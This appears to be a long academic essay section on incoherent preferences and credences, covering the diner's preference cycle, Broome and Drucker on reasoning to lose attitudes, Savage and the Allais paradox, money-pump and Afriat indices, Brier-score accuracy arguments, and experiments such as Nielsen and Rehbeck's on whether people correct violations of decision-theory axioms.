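Completeness is less straightforward. An agent with no preference between onion and pineapple could fill the gap with a rule that has no premises, such as "always come to prefer onion to pineapple". But if she prefers pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, the rule gives her the diner's cycle. Dietrich and colleagues generalise this by considering an agent with no attitudes at all. Any rule that gives her an attitude must do so without premises, so it gives the same attitude to everyone, including people whose other attitudes conflict with it. A rule that applied only to people without conflicting attitudes would avoid this, but it would have to start from the absence of those attitudes.

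Dietrich and colleagues suggest that rationality may not always require completeness. If nothing in an agent's attitudes supports a preference between an apple and an orange, it is hard to see why rationality would require her to have one. They do not think the consistency requirement can be dropped in the same way, because any plausible theory of rationality will forbid some combinations of attitudes.

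### The transitivity rule applied to a cycle

If the diner applies the transitivity rule to each pair of her preferences, she infers A ≻ C, B ≻ A and C ≻ B, the same reversed cycle that the narrow-scope requirement led to. But reasoning doesn't remove any preferences, so she keeps her original three and now prefers each slice to both of the others. This is impossible on the usual definition, because preferring onion to pineapple includes not preferring pineapple to onion. Dietrich and colleagues treat the two preferences as separate mental states that a person can have at once, and they count the requirement not to have both as another consistency requirement.

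From A ≻ B and B ≻ A, she can also use the rule to infer A ≻ A, a preference for the onion slice over itself, and she can do the same for the other two slices. She then satisfies transitivity, because she has every preference it requires. But she now has two cycles instead of one, running in opposite directions, and three pairs of contradictory preferences. The proof that reasoning preserves consistency doesn't apply to her, because her preferences were inconsistent before she started.

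Her choices would suffer too. Suppose only onion and pineapple are on offer, and she has a rule of intending to take whatever she prefers to everything else available. She can reason to an intention to take the onion and to an intention to take the pineapple, and no further reasoning can remove either one. Dietrich and colleagues find a similar problem in the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bales of hay. Broome thinks the ass could save itself by reasoning to an intention to eat either bale, but nothing in his account prevents it from forming an intention to eat one and another to eat the other.

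A real diner would stop long before she preferred a slice to itself, but she would still have at least the cycle she began with. To become more coherent, she would have to drop her preference for mushroom over onion when she inferred the opposite preference, and no Broomean rule provides for that.

### Why knowing the requirement is not enough

The diner might try using the requirement itself as a premise: "Rationality forbids cycles, so I'll stop preferring mushroom to onion." Dietrich and colleagues describe several obstacles to this reasoning in their paper on Savage.

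An agent can believe in a requirement without having a rule for meeting it. A rule is hers only if following it seems right to her, and believing that it would have good results isn't enough to make it seem right.

She might instead have a general rule for reasoning from the belief that rationality requires an attitude to the intention to have it. But the ban on cycles requires her to lack at least one of three attitudes, not to have any particular one, and because it has wide scope it doesn't determine which she should lack.

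Suppose the diner still forms an intention to lose her preference for mushroom over onion. She then needs a way to carry it out. Broome doubts that people can change their preferences directly by a mental act, whether a preference is a belief about what is better or a stronger desire for one thing than another. He also considers a broader sense of preference, in which she prefers onion if she is in a state that would typically lead her to choose it. Some preferences in this sense are intentions, and people can reason their way to intentions. Broome thinks this sense is artificial, but it would let the diner acquire a preference for onion by deciding to order it from now on, though she might still find mushroom more appealing every time.

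She can also conclude that she ought not to prefer mushroom to onion. This adds a belief about her preferences but does not change the preferences themselves. The belief may later cause the preference to fade, but on Broome's account that change is not reasoning.

### Reasoning that ends in giving something up

Broome's restriction is controversial. Drucker (2021), in *Reasoning Beyond Belief (Acquisition)*, argues that people can reason to the loss of an attitude as well as to a new one. In one of his examples, someone believes that the bear that broke into a store came from the local zoo. She then remembers that the local circus also has a bear, and concludes that the culprit didn't necessarily come from the zoo. She has given up a belief, apparently by reasoning. Later she is tempted to be angry with whoever let the bear out, but reflects that the zoo keeper and the circus leader are both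 good people and that it must have been an accident, and concludes, "So I don't hate them at all."

Drucker's general principle is that if an argument can convince us, and its conclusion expresses a change in attitude, we can reason to that change. He thinks this matters for whether consistency requirements apply to us, because if only automatic processes could remove an attitude, we could no more be required to lose it than to digest food in a certain way.

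If Drucker is right, the diner may be able to reason her way out of the cycle. Suppose she notices that the mushroom slice is only a penny cheaper and slightly lighter than the onion but tastes far worse. She could conclude, "So I don't want it more than the onion after all." This argument relies on her concerns, not on transitivity. If her concerns support all three preferences, she would need a rule for cycles, such as "from X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, drop any preference for Z over X". If she applies this rule to all three pairs at once, she is left with no preferences among the slices. If she applies it to one pair at a time, she loses only one preference, because the rule no longer applies once the cycle is broken, and which preference she loses depends on where she starts.

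### How Savage changed his mind

Savage is the best-known example of someone who corrected himself. In May 1952, he presented his axioms at a symposium on risk in Paris. During a lunch break, Maurice Allais asked him to make the pair of choices now named after Allais. The first was between $500,000 for certain (Gamble 1) and an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (Gamble 2). The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3) and a 10% chance of $2,500,000 (Gamble 4).

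Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, which violated the theory he had come to present. He later explained why many people do the same. In the first choice, the chance of a very large fortune doesn't seem to make up for even a small risk of missing a large one. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so people choose the larger prize.

He changed his mind after picturing the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

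| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct what happened next in four steps:

1. Savage brings his original preferences, including the one for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, to the new description.
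2. He finds that he would rather have Gamble 3 than Gamble 4 if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, and that he doesn't mind which he has if any other ticket does. He also thinks that one of the first eleven might come up. These reactions are automatic.
3. He reasons from them to a preference for Gamble 3 over Gamble 4, using the rule that if one option is better in some cases that might arise and just as good in the rest, he should prefer it.
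4. He now has two contradictory preferences. He considers them together and finds that the old one has gone.

Savage didn't describe the last step for these gambles. Dietrich and colleagues infer it from what he wrote about losing a preference when he noticed a cycle.

This account avoids Broome's objection because Savage uses reasoning only in the third step, where he adds a preference and so satisfies a closedness requirement. His premises are about tickets and money, not about what rationality requires, and he doesn't claim that reasoning removed his old preference.

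But another person could follow Savage through the first three steps and then lose the new preference instead of the old one. Reasoning did not make Savage's new preference more secure, because he reasoned from his reaction to tickets 1 to 11, which was as automatic as his reaction at lunch. Allais's description was also complete, giving every prize and probability. Dietrich and colleagues think Savage kept the new preference because he approved of the ticket description, which is understandable, since his theory defines an act by its consequences in each possible state of the world. Someone without that theory might see no reason to favour the tickets over the percentages. Her old preference might also return when she next saw the percentages, and Savage admitted that he still felt drawn to his own. In one small experiment, most people who heard his argument kept their original choices.

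Savage's own illustration of an error has the same problem. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, because the difference seems trifling. He then reflects that if he already had the car, he would never spend that much on a radio, and decides he was about to make a mistake. But Savage doesn't explain why the second comparison is correct. The man could just as well conclude that he is too careful with small sums.

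The diner could try Savage's method. She infers a preference for onion over mushroom from her other two preferences, compares it with her old preference for mushroom over onion, and sees which one remains. If the old one fades, she has the onion repair she wanted. But if she had started with her preferences for pineapple over mushroom and mushroom over onion, the same process could have given her the pineapple repair. Savage also had a new description of the two gambles that changed how he felt about them. But when the diner describes the slices by taste, lightness and price and counts how many of these concerns favor one slice over another, she gets the same three preferences as before.

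### Letting other processes do the work

Dietrich and colleagues suggest three ways in which reasoning might lead to the loss of an attitude without removing it directly:

- It might remove the grounds for the attitude, which then disappears by itself.
- It might produce a conflicting attitude that prevents the old one from being renewed. For example, someone's belief that it is raining might lapse after she comes to believe that the sun is shining.
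- It might produce a conscious attitude that crowds out an unconscious one.

The first of these processes can be guided by what the diner cares about. Suppose she works out that a discount makes the onion slice as cheap as the mushroom. Mushroom is then better on only one of her concerns, lightness, so she no longer has grounds for preferring it. The other two processes favour whichever attitude is newer or more conscious. That may be the wrong one, since a preference she formed without thinking may reflect her concerns better than one she inferred from a rule.

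People can also arrange for something else to change their attitudes. Broome mentions hypnosis, a programme of self-persuasion and, in science fiction, a pill. Dietrich and colleagues add that someone who browses in an expensive department store instead of a discount supermarket exposes herself to things that will make her want luxuries. They compare Savage's decision to think in terms of tickets with a shopper's decision to stay out of the expensive store.

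Reasoning can guide a choice like this, even if it can't remove a preference. If the diner wants to lose her preference for mushroom over onion and believes she needs a hypnotist to do so, she can reason her way to an intention to book one. This also weakens Drucker's comparison with digestion. Nobody can digest at will, but a person with indigestion can have a good reason to take a tablet.

The diner still has to tell the hypnotist which repair she wants. If she cares how many ordinary choices each repair would spoil, she can ask for the onion repair. If nothing favours one repair over another, she is like a traveller in an example Dietrich and Staras adapt from Broome. The traveller intends to visit Venice and believes that the boat and the train are equally good ways to get there. One of their suggestions is that the traveller reasons only as far as an intention to take one or the other,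 and an automatic process then settles which. They compare this with someone who goes into a shop to buy a bottle of wine and picks the one on the left because she saw it first. The diner could likewise end up with the pineapple repair because the hypnotist listed it first.

An agent that could edit its own preferences, like the self-modifying AI systems Omohundro describes, would not need a hypnotist. The theorem about consistency wouldn't limit it either, since an edit can delete a preference. But it would have to decide which preference to delete, and the deletion might not last. Suppose the diner could erase her preference for mushroom over onion but still formed her preferences by counting concerns. The next time she compared the two slices, she would see that mushroom was lighter and cheaper and prefer it again. To make the change last, she would have to change how she forms her preferences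 or what she cares about.

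## Whether becoming less incoherent is an improvement

Few agents could remove every inconsistency from their preferences, even with a hypnotist's help, but many could become less incoherent. An agent that values an apple at both $1 and $2 loses $1 each time it buys an apple at the higher price and sells it at the lower one. If it reduced its higher valuation to $1.10, it would lose only 10 cents each time.

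Narrowing the gap between the agent's two prices from a dollar to ten cents is a clear gain if the agent goes through one round of trades. The gain is even bigger if each round takes the trader 15 cents' worth of effort, because he will no longer bother. But a patient trader with no costs can still take a dollar from the agent over ten rounds. Narrowing the gap therefore limits the total loss only if something else limits the number of rounds.

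### Measuring incoherent choice

Economists measure incoherence by comparing what a shopper bought with what else she could have afforded. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example with two purchases, scaled up here to $10 a day. On Monday, bread costs 50 cents and cheese $1, and she buys four loaves and eight pieces of cheese. On Tuesday, bread costs $1 and cheese 50 cents, and she buys ten loaves. Tuesday's basket would have cost $5 on Monday, and Monday's would have cost $8 on Tuesday. Each day she passed over the other basket although it was cheaper, so her choices reveal a preference for each basket over the other.

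Three common measures give different accounts of this conflict:

- Afriat's efficiency index, named after the economist Sydney Afriat, depends on how much we must shrink her budgets to remove the conflict. If we count only alternatives that cost less than 80% of what she spent, Monday's basket no longer counts as an alternative on Tuesday, and the conflict disappears. Her index is 0.8, where 1 means full consistency.
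- The Houtman-Maks index depends on the fewest purchases we must discard to make the rest consistent. Here it is one out of two.
- The money-pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) introduced in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, is the share of her spending that a trader could extract. He could buy each basket on its cheaper day, for $13 in total, and sell them to her for the $20 she spent. His profit of $7 is 35% of her spending.

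Afriat's index depends on the weakest link in a cycle, while the money-pump index adds up all the links. Echenique and colleagues show that the two can differ widely. In one version of their example, a shopper makes three purchases, spending 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. At the prices she faced each time, the next basket in her cycle would have cost 10 cents, 10 cents and 1 cent. The slightest reduction in her budgets breaks the cycle, so Afriat's index is 1. But a trader could extract 99 of the 120 cents she spends, or 82.5%.

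Whether someone counts as having improved can also depend on which measure we use. Echenique describes Alice, who shops by the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, and Bob, who alternates between two sets of tastes. Both have an Afriat index of 0.8. We would have to discard one of Alice's ten purchases to make the rest consistent, but five of Bob's. If Bob became like Alice, his Houtman-Maks index would improve greatly, but his Afriat index would stay the same.

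Removing a cycle can even raise the average loss per cycle. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, works through three purchases containing three cycles, from which a trader could extract 25%, 12.5% and 20% of the spending involved, an average of about 19.2%. A shopper with only the 25% and 20% cycles would have one fewer cycle but a higher average, 22.5%.

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 households and found inconsistencies in 396. But a trader could typically extract only about 6% of a household's food spending, or $12.80 a month, and errors in the recorded prices could account for that amount. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the supermarket purchases of 1,055 people with their choices between risky investments in an experiment. People who were more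 consistent in one setting were no more consistent in the other, on any of the indices used. This suggests that someone who becomes more coherent about groceries shouldn't expect to become more coherent about investments.

### When one fault protects against another

Removing one fault can make an agent worse off if another remains. Economists call this the problem of the second best, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic mentions it as a possible defence of the view that someone who is irrational in one respect may do better to be irrational in others too.

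Suppose the diner has her usual cyclic preferences but also refuses to swap any food she already has, even for a slice she prefers. In the Upfront Money Pump, she knows she would refuse both the pineapple and the mushroom, so she has no reason to pay the trader to go away. She keeps her onion slice and her penny. If she overcomes her refusal to swap but her preferences remain cyclic, she will pay the trader to go away.

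The refusal is still a fault by her own lights, because it leaves her with onion when someone offers her mushroom for free. If each of her preferences is worth two cents to her, every ordinary offer she refuses costs her two cents, while every meeting with the trader would cost her one cent if she didn't refuse. The habit of refusing is worth keeping only if she meets traders more than twice as often as she gets ordinary offers. For almost anyone, dropping it would be an improvement even if the cycle remained. If she can drop both, she should drop the cycle first, so that the trader can never exploit her.

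### Why incoherent beliefs are different

Philosophers have a stronger argument for coherence in beliefs. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses Joshua, who has a credence (a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. These credences are incoherent because they should add up to 1.

One way to measure inaccuracy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between someone's credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If the coin lands heads, Joshua's score is (1 − 0.2)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.68, and it is the same for tails. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, his score would be 0.5 however the coin landed, so he would be more accurate in both cases.

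We can see why by plotting credence in heads against credence in tails. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between them. The nearest point on that line to Joshua's (0.2, 0.2) is (0.5, 0.5), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, his squared distance from either outcome is his squared distance from (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.18, plus the squared distance from there to the outcome, which is 0.5. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore reduces his squared distance from the actual outcome by 0.18, whether the coin lands heads or tails.

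Bruno de Finetti proved that, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better Brier score whatever turns out to be true, and that no coherent set can be beaten in this way. He regarded the scores as practical penalties. James Joyce extended the result to other measures in 1998 and treated it as an argument about accuracy, which many philosophers consider the purpose of credences.

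Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel asked whether someone who can't become fully coherent still benefits from getting closer. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), they show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One is to move straight towards the nearest coherent credences. In Joshua's case, this also reduces his sure loss if someone buys a $1 bet on heads and a $1 bet on tails from him at the prices he considers fair.

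| Joshua's credences in heads and tails | Brier score, however the coin lands | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.68 | 60 cents |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.545 | 30 cents |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | nothing |

Other ways of becoming less incoherent don't guarantee this. If Joshua moved to 0.9 and 0.15, his credences would almost add up to 1, but his score would be about 1.53 if the coin landed tails.

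The shortest path isn't always the best one either. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. Konek, following Joyce, argues that he should then keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. Halfway there, at 0.2 and 0.5, his score would be 0.89 if the coin landed heads and 0.29 if it landed tails, so he might become less accurate than he was. But given the chances, his expected score is 0.41, which is better than the 0.545 he would have halfway along the shortest path. The sure loss is 30 cents at either halfway point, so it doesn't show which path is better.

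Becoming coherent in the wrong way can also make his choices worse. Suppose one option pays him $3 on heads and $4 on tails, while another costs him $1 on heads and pays $6 on tails. Given the chances, the first is worth $3.80 on average and the second $4.60. If he goes by his present credence in heads, he takes the second, but if he raised that credence to 0.5, he would take the first. Konek concludes that exposure to a sure loss is a reliable sign of a defect in someone's credences but a poor measure of how well they guide action.

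### Incoherence and luck

Babic objects that we can't use degrees of incoherence to compare how rational people are, because the comparison may depend on luck. In a simplified example, Carol and Dan know that a coin has either two heads or two tails. Carol's credence is 1 that it has two heads and 0.6 that it has two tails, while Dan's credences are 0.5 and 0.9. When they see the coin land, each drops the possibility it rules out and leaves the other credence as it was. Carol is then less incoherent than Dan if the coin landed heads, and more incoherent if it landed tails.

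| | Total of Carol's credences | Total of Dan's credences |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| After heads | 1 | 0.5 |
| After tails | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In Babic's example, Carol and Dan each have credences about every possible bias of a coin. Carol's credences add up to infinity and Dan's to about 3.14. A coherent total is 1, so Dan starts out closer to coherence. If the coin lands tails, he stays closer. If it lands heads, Carol's total becomes exactly 1 and Dan's becomes about 1.57, so she is now closer than he is, although both responded to the evidence in the same way.

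The result depends on how incoherent people update. After learning something, Bayesians normally rescale their credences to add up to 1, which would make Carol and Dan coherent at once. Babic leaves out this step because it would erase the incoherence that the theory is meant to grade. But De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard rule isn't defined for incoherent credences, and they look for a condition that a good updating plan should meet whatever the starting credences. A different updating rule might avoid the problem.

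Babic's objection is stronger against ranking people by their incoherence than against trying to reduce one's own. Dan can't know before the toss how the coin will land, but moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences would make him more accurate either way. Babic also finds compelling the practical argument that less incoherent people face smaller sure losses.

### Whether preferences have a yardstick

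Accuracy gives Joshua a standard independent of his credences, because his confidence doesn't affect how the coin lands. The diner has no such standard if her own lights are just her pairwise preferences. When she faced only separate choices between two slices, keeping her cycle was never worse than repairing it and sometimes better, so in her case, unlike Joshua's, incoherence dominated coherence.

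The same difficulty affects the economists' measures. Many studies interpret an Afriat index of 0.8 as showing that a shopper wastes 20% of her income. Echenique objects that waste implies a goal she could have achieved for less. Her goal can't be to maximise utility, since no utility function fits her choices. If she only wanted the same two baskets, she could have bought each on its cheaper day and saved 35%. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) connects the money a trader could extract with wasted utility, but it uses a kind of utility in which each basket has a fixed worth in money. A shopper who doesn't value baskets that way could reject that standard.

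The diner's concerns might provide a standard for measuring improvement. Suppose they determine how good each slice is overall, but she can't tell how they rank the slices. We can then treat her preferences as three beliefs: that onion is better than pineapple, pineapple better than mushroom, and mushroom better than onion. She is certain of all three, though at most two can be true. By the same geometry as in Joshua's case, the nearest coherent credences are two thirds in each.

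| What her concerns support | Brier score if she is certain of all three | Brier score if she is two-thirds confident in each |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three repairs | 1 | 0.67 |
| One of the other three rankings | 2 | 1 |
| The cycle itself | 0 | 0.33 |

If there is a correct ranking, she becomes more accurate whichever it is. But the accuracy argument supports only being less sure of her preferences, not choosing any particular repair, because two-thirds confidence in each preference is what she would have if she thought the three repairs equally likely to be right. Adopting the onion repair with full confidence would be riskier. If the pineapple repair were correct, she would then have two of the three pairs wrong, instead of the one she gets wrong with her cycle.

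The last row of the table matters if her concerns support the cycle, as they do when she counts how many of them favour each slice. All three beliefs are then true, so becoming less confident in them would make her less accurate.

### Moving towards coherence or away from it

Grace asked why an incoherent agent should conclude that it ought to become more coherent rather than less. Suppose the apple trader wants money, might meet someone who would exploit it, and knows nothing about what apples are worth apart from its two prices. It then has more reason to narrow the gap between those prices than to widen it. Raising the higher price to $3 would double its loss per round, while narrowing the gap from either end would reduce the loss. Narrowing would also make it turn down some trades, such as buying an apple for $1.50, but that trade is a gain at one of its present prices and a loss at the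 other, so the trader can't tell whether it would be worse off without it.

The answer can change once the agent has a standard to judge its prices by. Suppose it buys apples for a user, and each apple is worth $2 to that user. If it narrows its prices to $1 and $1.10, it saves 90 cents a round but turns down apples at $1.50, each of which would have gained the user 50 cents. If it narrows them to $1.90 and $2, it saves the same 90 cents and still buys those apples.

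An agent can even have a reason to become less coherent. Suppose it values apples at $1 whether it is buying or selling, when they are really worth $2 to it. Its prices are coherent, but it turns down every apple offered at $1.50. If it can correct only its buying price, raising that to $2 lets a trader take $1 from it each round by selling it an apple for $2 and buying it back for $1. The change is still worthwhile if the agent buys more than two apples at $1.50 for every round it loses to a trader.

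The diner could also make a partial reform by weakening one of her preferences. Suppose her preference for onion over pineapple fell from two cents to half a cent. Her ordinary choices would stay the same, and in the Upfront Money Pump she would no longer pay the penny, because she would rather have the pineapple. As with the pineapple repair, though, she likes that result less than paying the penny, given the preferences she has before the reform.

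## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Real people, like the imaginary diner, have inconsistent preferences, and experimenters can show them their choices and ask whether they want to change them. Gilboa (2010) proposed that behaviour is irrational if the person would wish to change it after hearing it analysed, so the same cycle could be irrational for Savage and rational for the diner. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026), people who revise their choices after learning about the axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity, consider their earlier choices irrational. The standard theory may then still hold for people who have been taught the axioms. If people keep their choices, they regard them as rational, and the theory may be the wrong standard.

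Gilboa's test does not specify which of their own attitudes people should consult. Experimenters can find out whether someone accepts a principle by asking her, for example, if she wants to follow transitivity. They can also show her two of her conflicting choices side by side, without mentioning a principle, to see whether she keeps her preferences when she reconsiders them. The concerns behind her choices are harder to measure, and experimenters have mostly studied them indirectly, by asking for reasons or by making one possible reason easy to see.

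### Arguments for and against an axiom

In 1968, according to Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball's *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make a set of choices and read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory. He then discussed the principles with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. Most of their choices followed the principles either from the start or after the discussion, though other researchers worried that MacCrimmon had unintentionally steered the executives. In 1969, Amos Tversky reported that students often made intransitive choices but endorsed transitivity when he pointed out the inconsistency.

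In 1974 Tversky and Paul Slovic gave 29 people hypothetical Allais-type choices, and then a written argument against whatever each person had chosen. People who had violated the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of independence, read Savage's case for it, while those who had followed it read Allais's case for violating it. The violations persisted after people had read the arguments.

In a second experiment, people read both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, even in the Allais-type problem, where most of them followed the principle anyway. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found a similar mismatch in 1979, when they asked people to rate 20 rules. People typically rated the rules that conflict with decision theory higher, but their choices often contradicted their ratings. So the principles a person says she finds convincing may not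 be the ones she chooses by, and it is unclear which of the two reflects her own standards.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) report in *Reconsidering mistakes* that the economists Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed Slovic and Tversky's result in two large studies, published in 2024 and 2025. In the earlier study, 147 people chose for real money. About half of those who had violated the principle switched to following it after reading Savage's argument, but about a third of those who had followed it switched to Allais's pattern after reading Allais's argument. The share of participants who violated the principle was about 40% both before and after the reading.

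If Humphrey and Kruse had argued only with the people who violated the principle, they could have concluded that half of the violations were mistakes. By the same reasoning, a third of the people who obeyed it were also mistaken.

### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a three-stage experiment designed to confront people with their own commitments instead of an expert's arguments. The 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University.

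Participants first decided, for each rule, whether to let a computer apply it on their behalf or to choose for themselves. Each rule appeared as a diagram of coloured circles, and each circle stood for an unspecified lottery with prizes between $0 and $30. Under the transitivity rule, if a participant chose lottery A over B and B over C, the computer would choose A over C for her. Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants not to select a rule they thought would sometimes fail to give them their favourite option.

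Six of the rules were standard axioms. Besides transitivity and independence, they were:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks a lottery from a set of three also picks it when one of the other two is missing.
- Consistency: someone who picks one lottery over another always does so.
- Stochastic dominance: someone picks a lottery if, for every amount, it gives the better chance of winning more than that.
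- Branch independence, a close relative of independence: replacing a part that two lotteries share with something else doesn't change which one a person picks.

Another six rules were the opposites of these axioms, and six more were arbitrary fillers.

The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt people to break the rules. Finally, each participant saw every rule she had selected next to any of her choices that broke it. She could drop the rule, change her choices, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any answer at any stage could determine her pay, so she had reason to take each one seriously.

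On average, 85% of participants selected each axiom, and about 10% selected its opposite. For transitivity, the figures were 83% and 11%. Under the opposite of transitivity, the computer would choose C over A for anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C, producing a cycle like the diner's.

Selecting a rule didn't help people to follow it. Of those who selected transitivity, 43% went on to violate it. Across all six axioms, people broke the rules they had selected 30% of the time and the rules they had not selected 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they saw the conflicts, they responded as follows:

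| Rule | Number of conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
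| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people both dropped the rule and changed their choices, or made changes that left a conflict.

When people had selected transitivity and broken it, they usually kept the rule and changed their choices, as Savage did with his own cycle. When they had selected the opposite rule and broken it, they dropped it half the time and never changed their choices to fit it. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

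Participants might have changed their choices only because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck checked for this by including the opposites of the axioms, which a participant who obeyed every rule would also have obeyed. Benjamin and colleagues reply that the opposites are too unappealing for this check to settle the matter. People may have a good reason to violate an axiom, such as wanting to avoid regret, but nothing in the experiment reminded them of it, while the diagrams made each axiom look simple and sensible.

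Nielsen and Rehbeck's follow-up study, run online with 500 people, adds to this doubt. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its opposite. If people adapt their choices to a bad rule as readily as to a good one, their revisions are weak evidence that they accept the good one. People who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%), while people who did better were about equally likely to do either.

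One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and that they had switched all of them to follow the rule. This is a sensible way to use a rule, but if the participant had no clear preference to begin with, the rule settled an open choice rather than correcting a preference.

People may also have left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they selected more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last. Someone who ignores a conflict at the end of a long session has not necessarily decided that her choices were right.

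### Which violations people correct

Bayle and colleagues reran Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis and got the same numbers. They then changed the method to keep people with many violations, and axioms with many questions, from dominating the result. They also compared each axiom with its opposite. Overall, people still corrected violations of the axioms more often than violations of the opposites, but the difference was clear for only two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people see violations of those two as mistakes, and find no evidence that people see violations of the other four that way.

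The negative part of this conclusion is better supported for some axioms than for others. People corrected their violations of consistency in 79% of conflicts, more often than their violations of transitivity. This rate is not clearly different from the rate for the opposite rule, because so few people selected that rule that only seven conflicts arose. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for a larger sample. The negative conclusion is more plausible for independence and stochastic dominance, where people changed their choices in only about a third of conflicts.

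Bayle and colleagues suggest two explanations for those low rates. The first is that these axioms are harder to understand because they involve lotteries built out of other lotteries, so people may not recognise a violation even when someone points it out. The second is that people who violate independence reject it. The difference matters for Gilboa's test, because on the first explanation people would change their choices if they understood the axiom better, while on the second they understand it and disagree. We can't tell from how often people revise which explanation is right.

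The finding about transitivity has a different weakness. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three transitivity problems, one lottery was clearly better than the others. Cycles were rare in those two problems and were probably slips. People who correct such slips are like the diner who later checks the comparison of mushroom with onion that she made while on the phone. Their behaviour is not much evidence about people whose cycles reflect what they care about.

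Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment in March 2025, with 451 people in the United States. They tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because too few people had selected the opposite of transitivity to allow a good comparison. 78% of participants selected the axiom, but 51% selected its opposite, compared with 12% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Many participants had therefore either misunderstood the rules or selected them without much thought.

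People who had selected the axiom but violated it changed their choices to fit it in 21% of cases on average, compared with 7% for its opposite. This supports the original finding, but the effect is much smaller than in the laboratory, where the average for the axiom was about 71%.

### Cycles that people have a reason for

Herweg and colleagues changed the experiment to give people who reject the axioms a better chance to show it. They tested transitivity, consistency, branch independence and stochastic dominance with 237 people in Bonn, and made these changes:

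- They left out the opposite rules and the fillers, which might have made the axioms look better by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules.
- They showed what each lottery would pay in each possible outcome, so that people could see what they might miss by choosing the other one.
- They let everyone revise everything, including people who had not selected an axiom and people who had not violated it. All the choices that bore on an axiom appeared together.

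One of their transitivity problems used three lotteries, here called X, Y and Z:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Suppose someone hates finding out that she could have won much more. She may choose lottery Y over lottery X because X could leave her with €5 when Y would have paid €14. She may choose Z over Y because Y could leave her with €3 when Z would have paid €9. But she may choose X over Z because Z could leave her with €9 when X would have paid €24. Her preferences are then Z ≻ Y ≻ X ≻ Z. When Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden offered 100 people similar lotteries in 1991, 21 of them chose this way.

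This cycle is more like the diner's than a slip is, because it involves no false belief and the person can give a reason for each choice. It also resembles Maurice's preferences. He thought staying at home was cowardly only when the alternative was the mountains, and the regret a lottery might cause her likewise depends on which lottery she turned down.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and had changed her choices to fit it. They called it intentional if she ended up not endorsing the axiom and was still violating it. With 237 people and four axioms, there were 948 cases. In 59% of them, the person had not violated the axiom at first. Another 16% were mostly violations that fitted neither definition. The remaining 25% were clearly one kind or the other, and about 70% of these were intentional (73% for transitivity).

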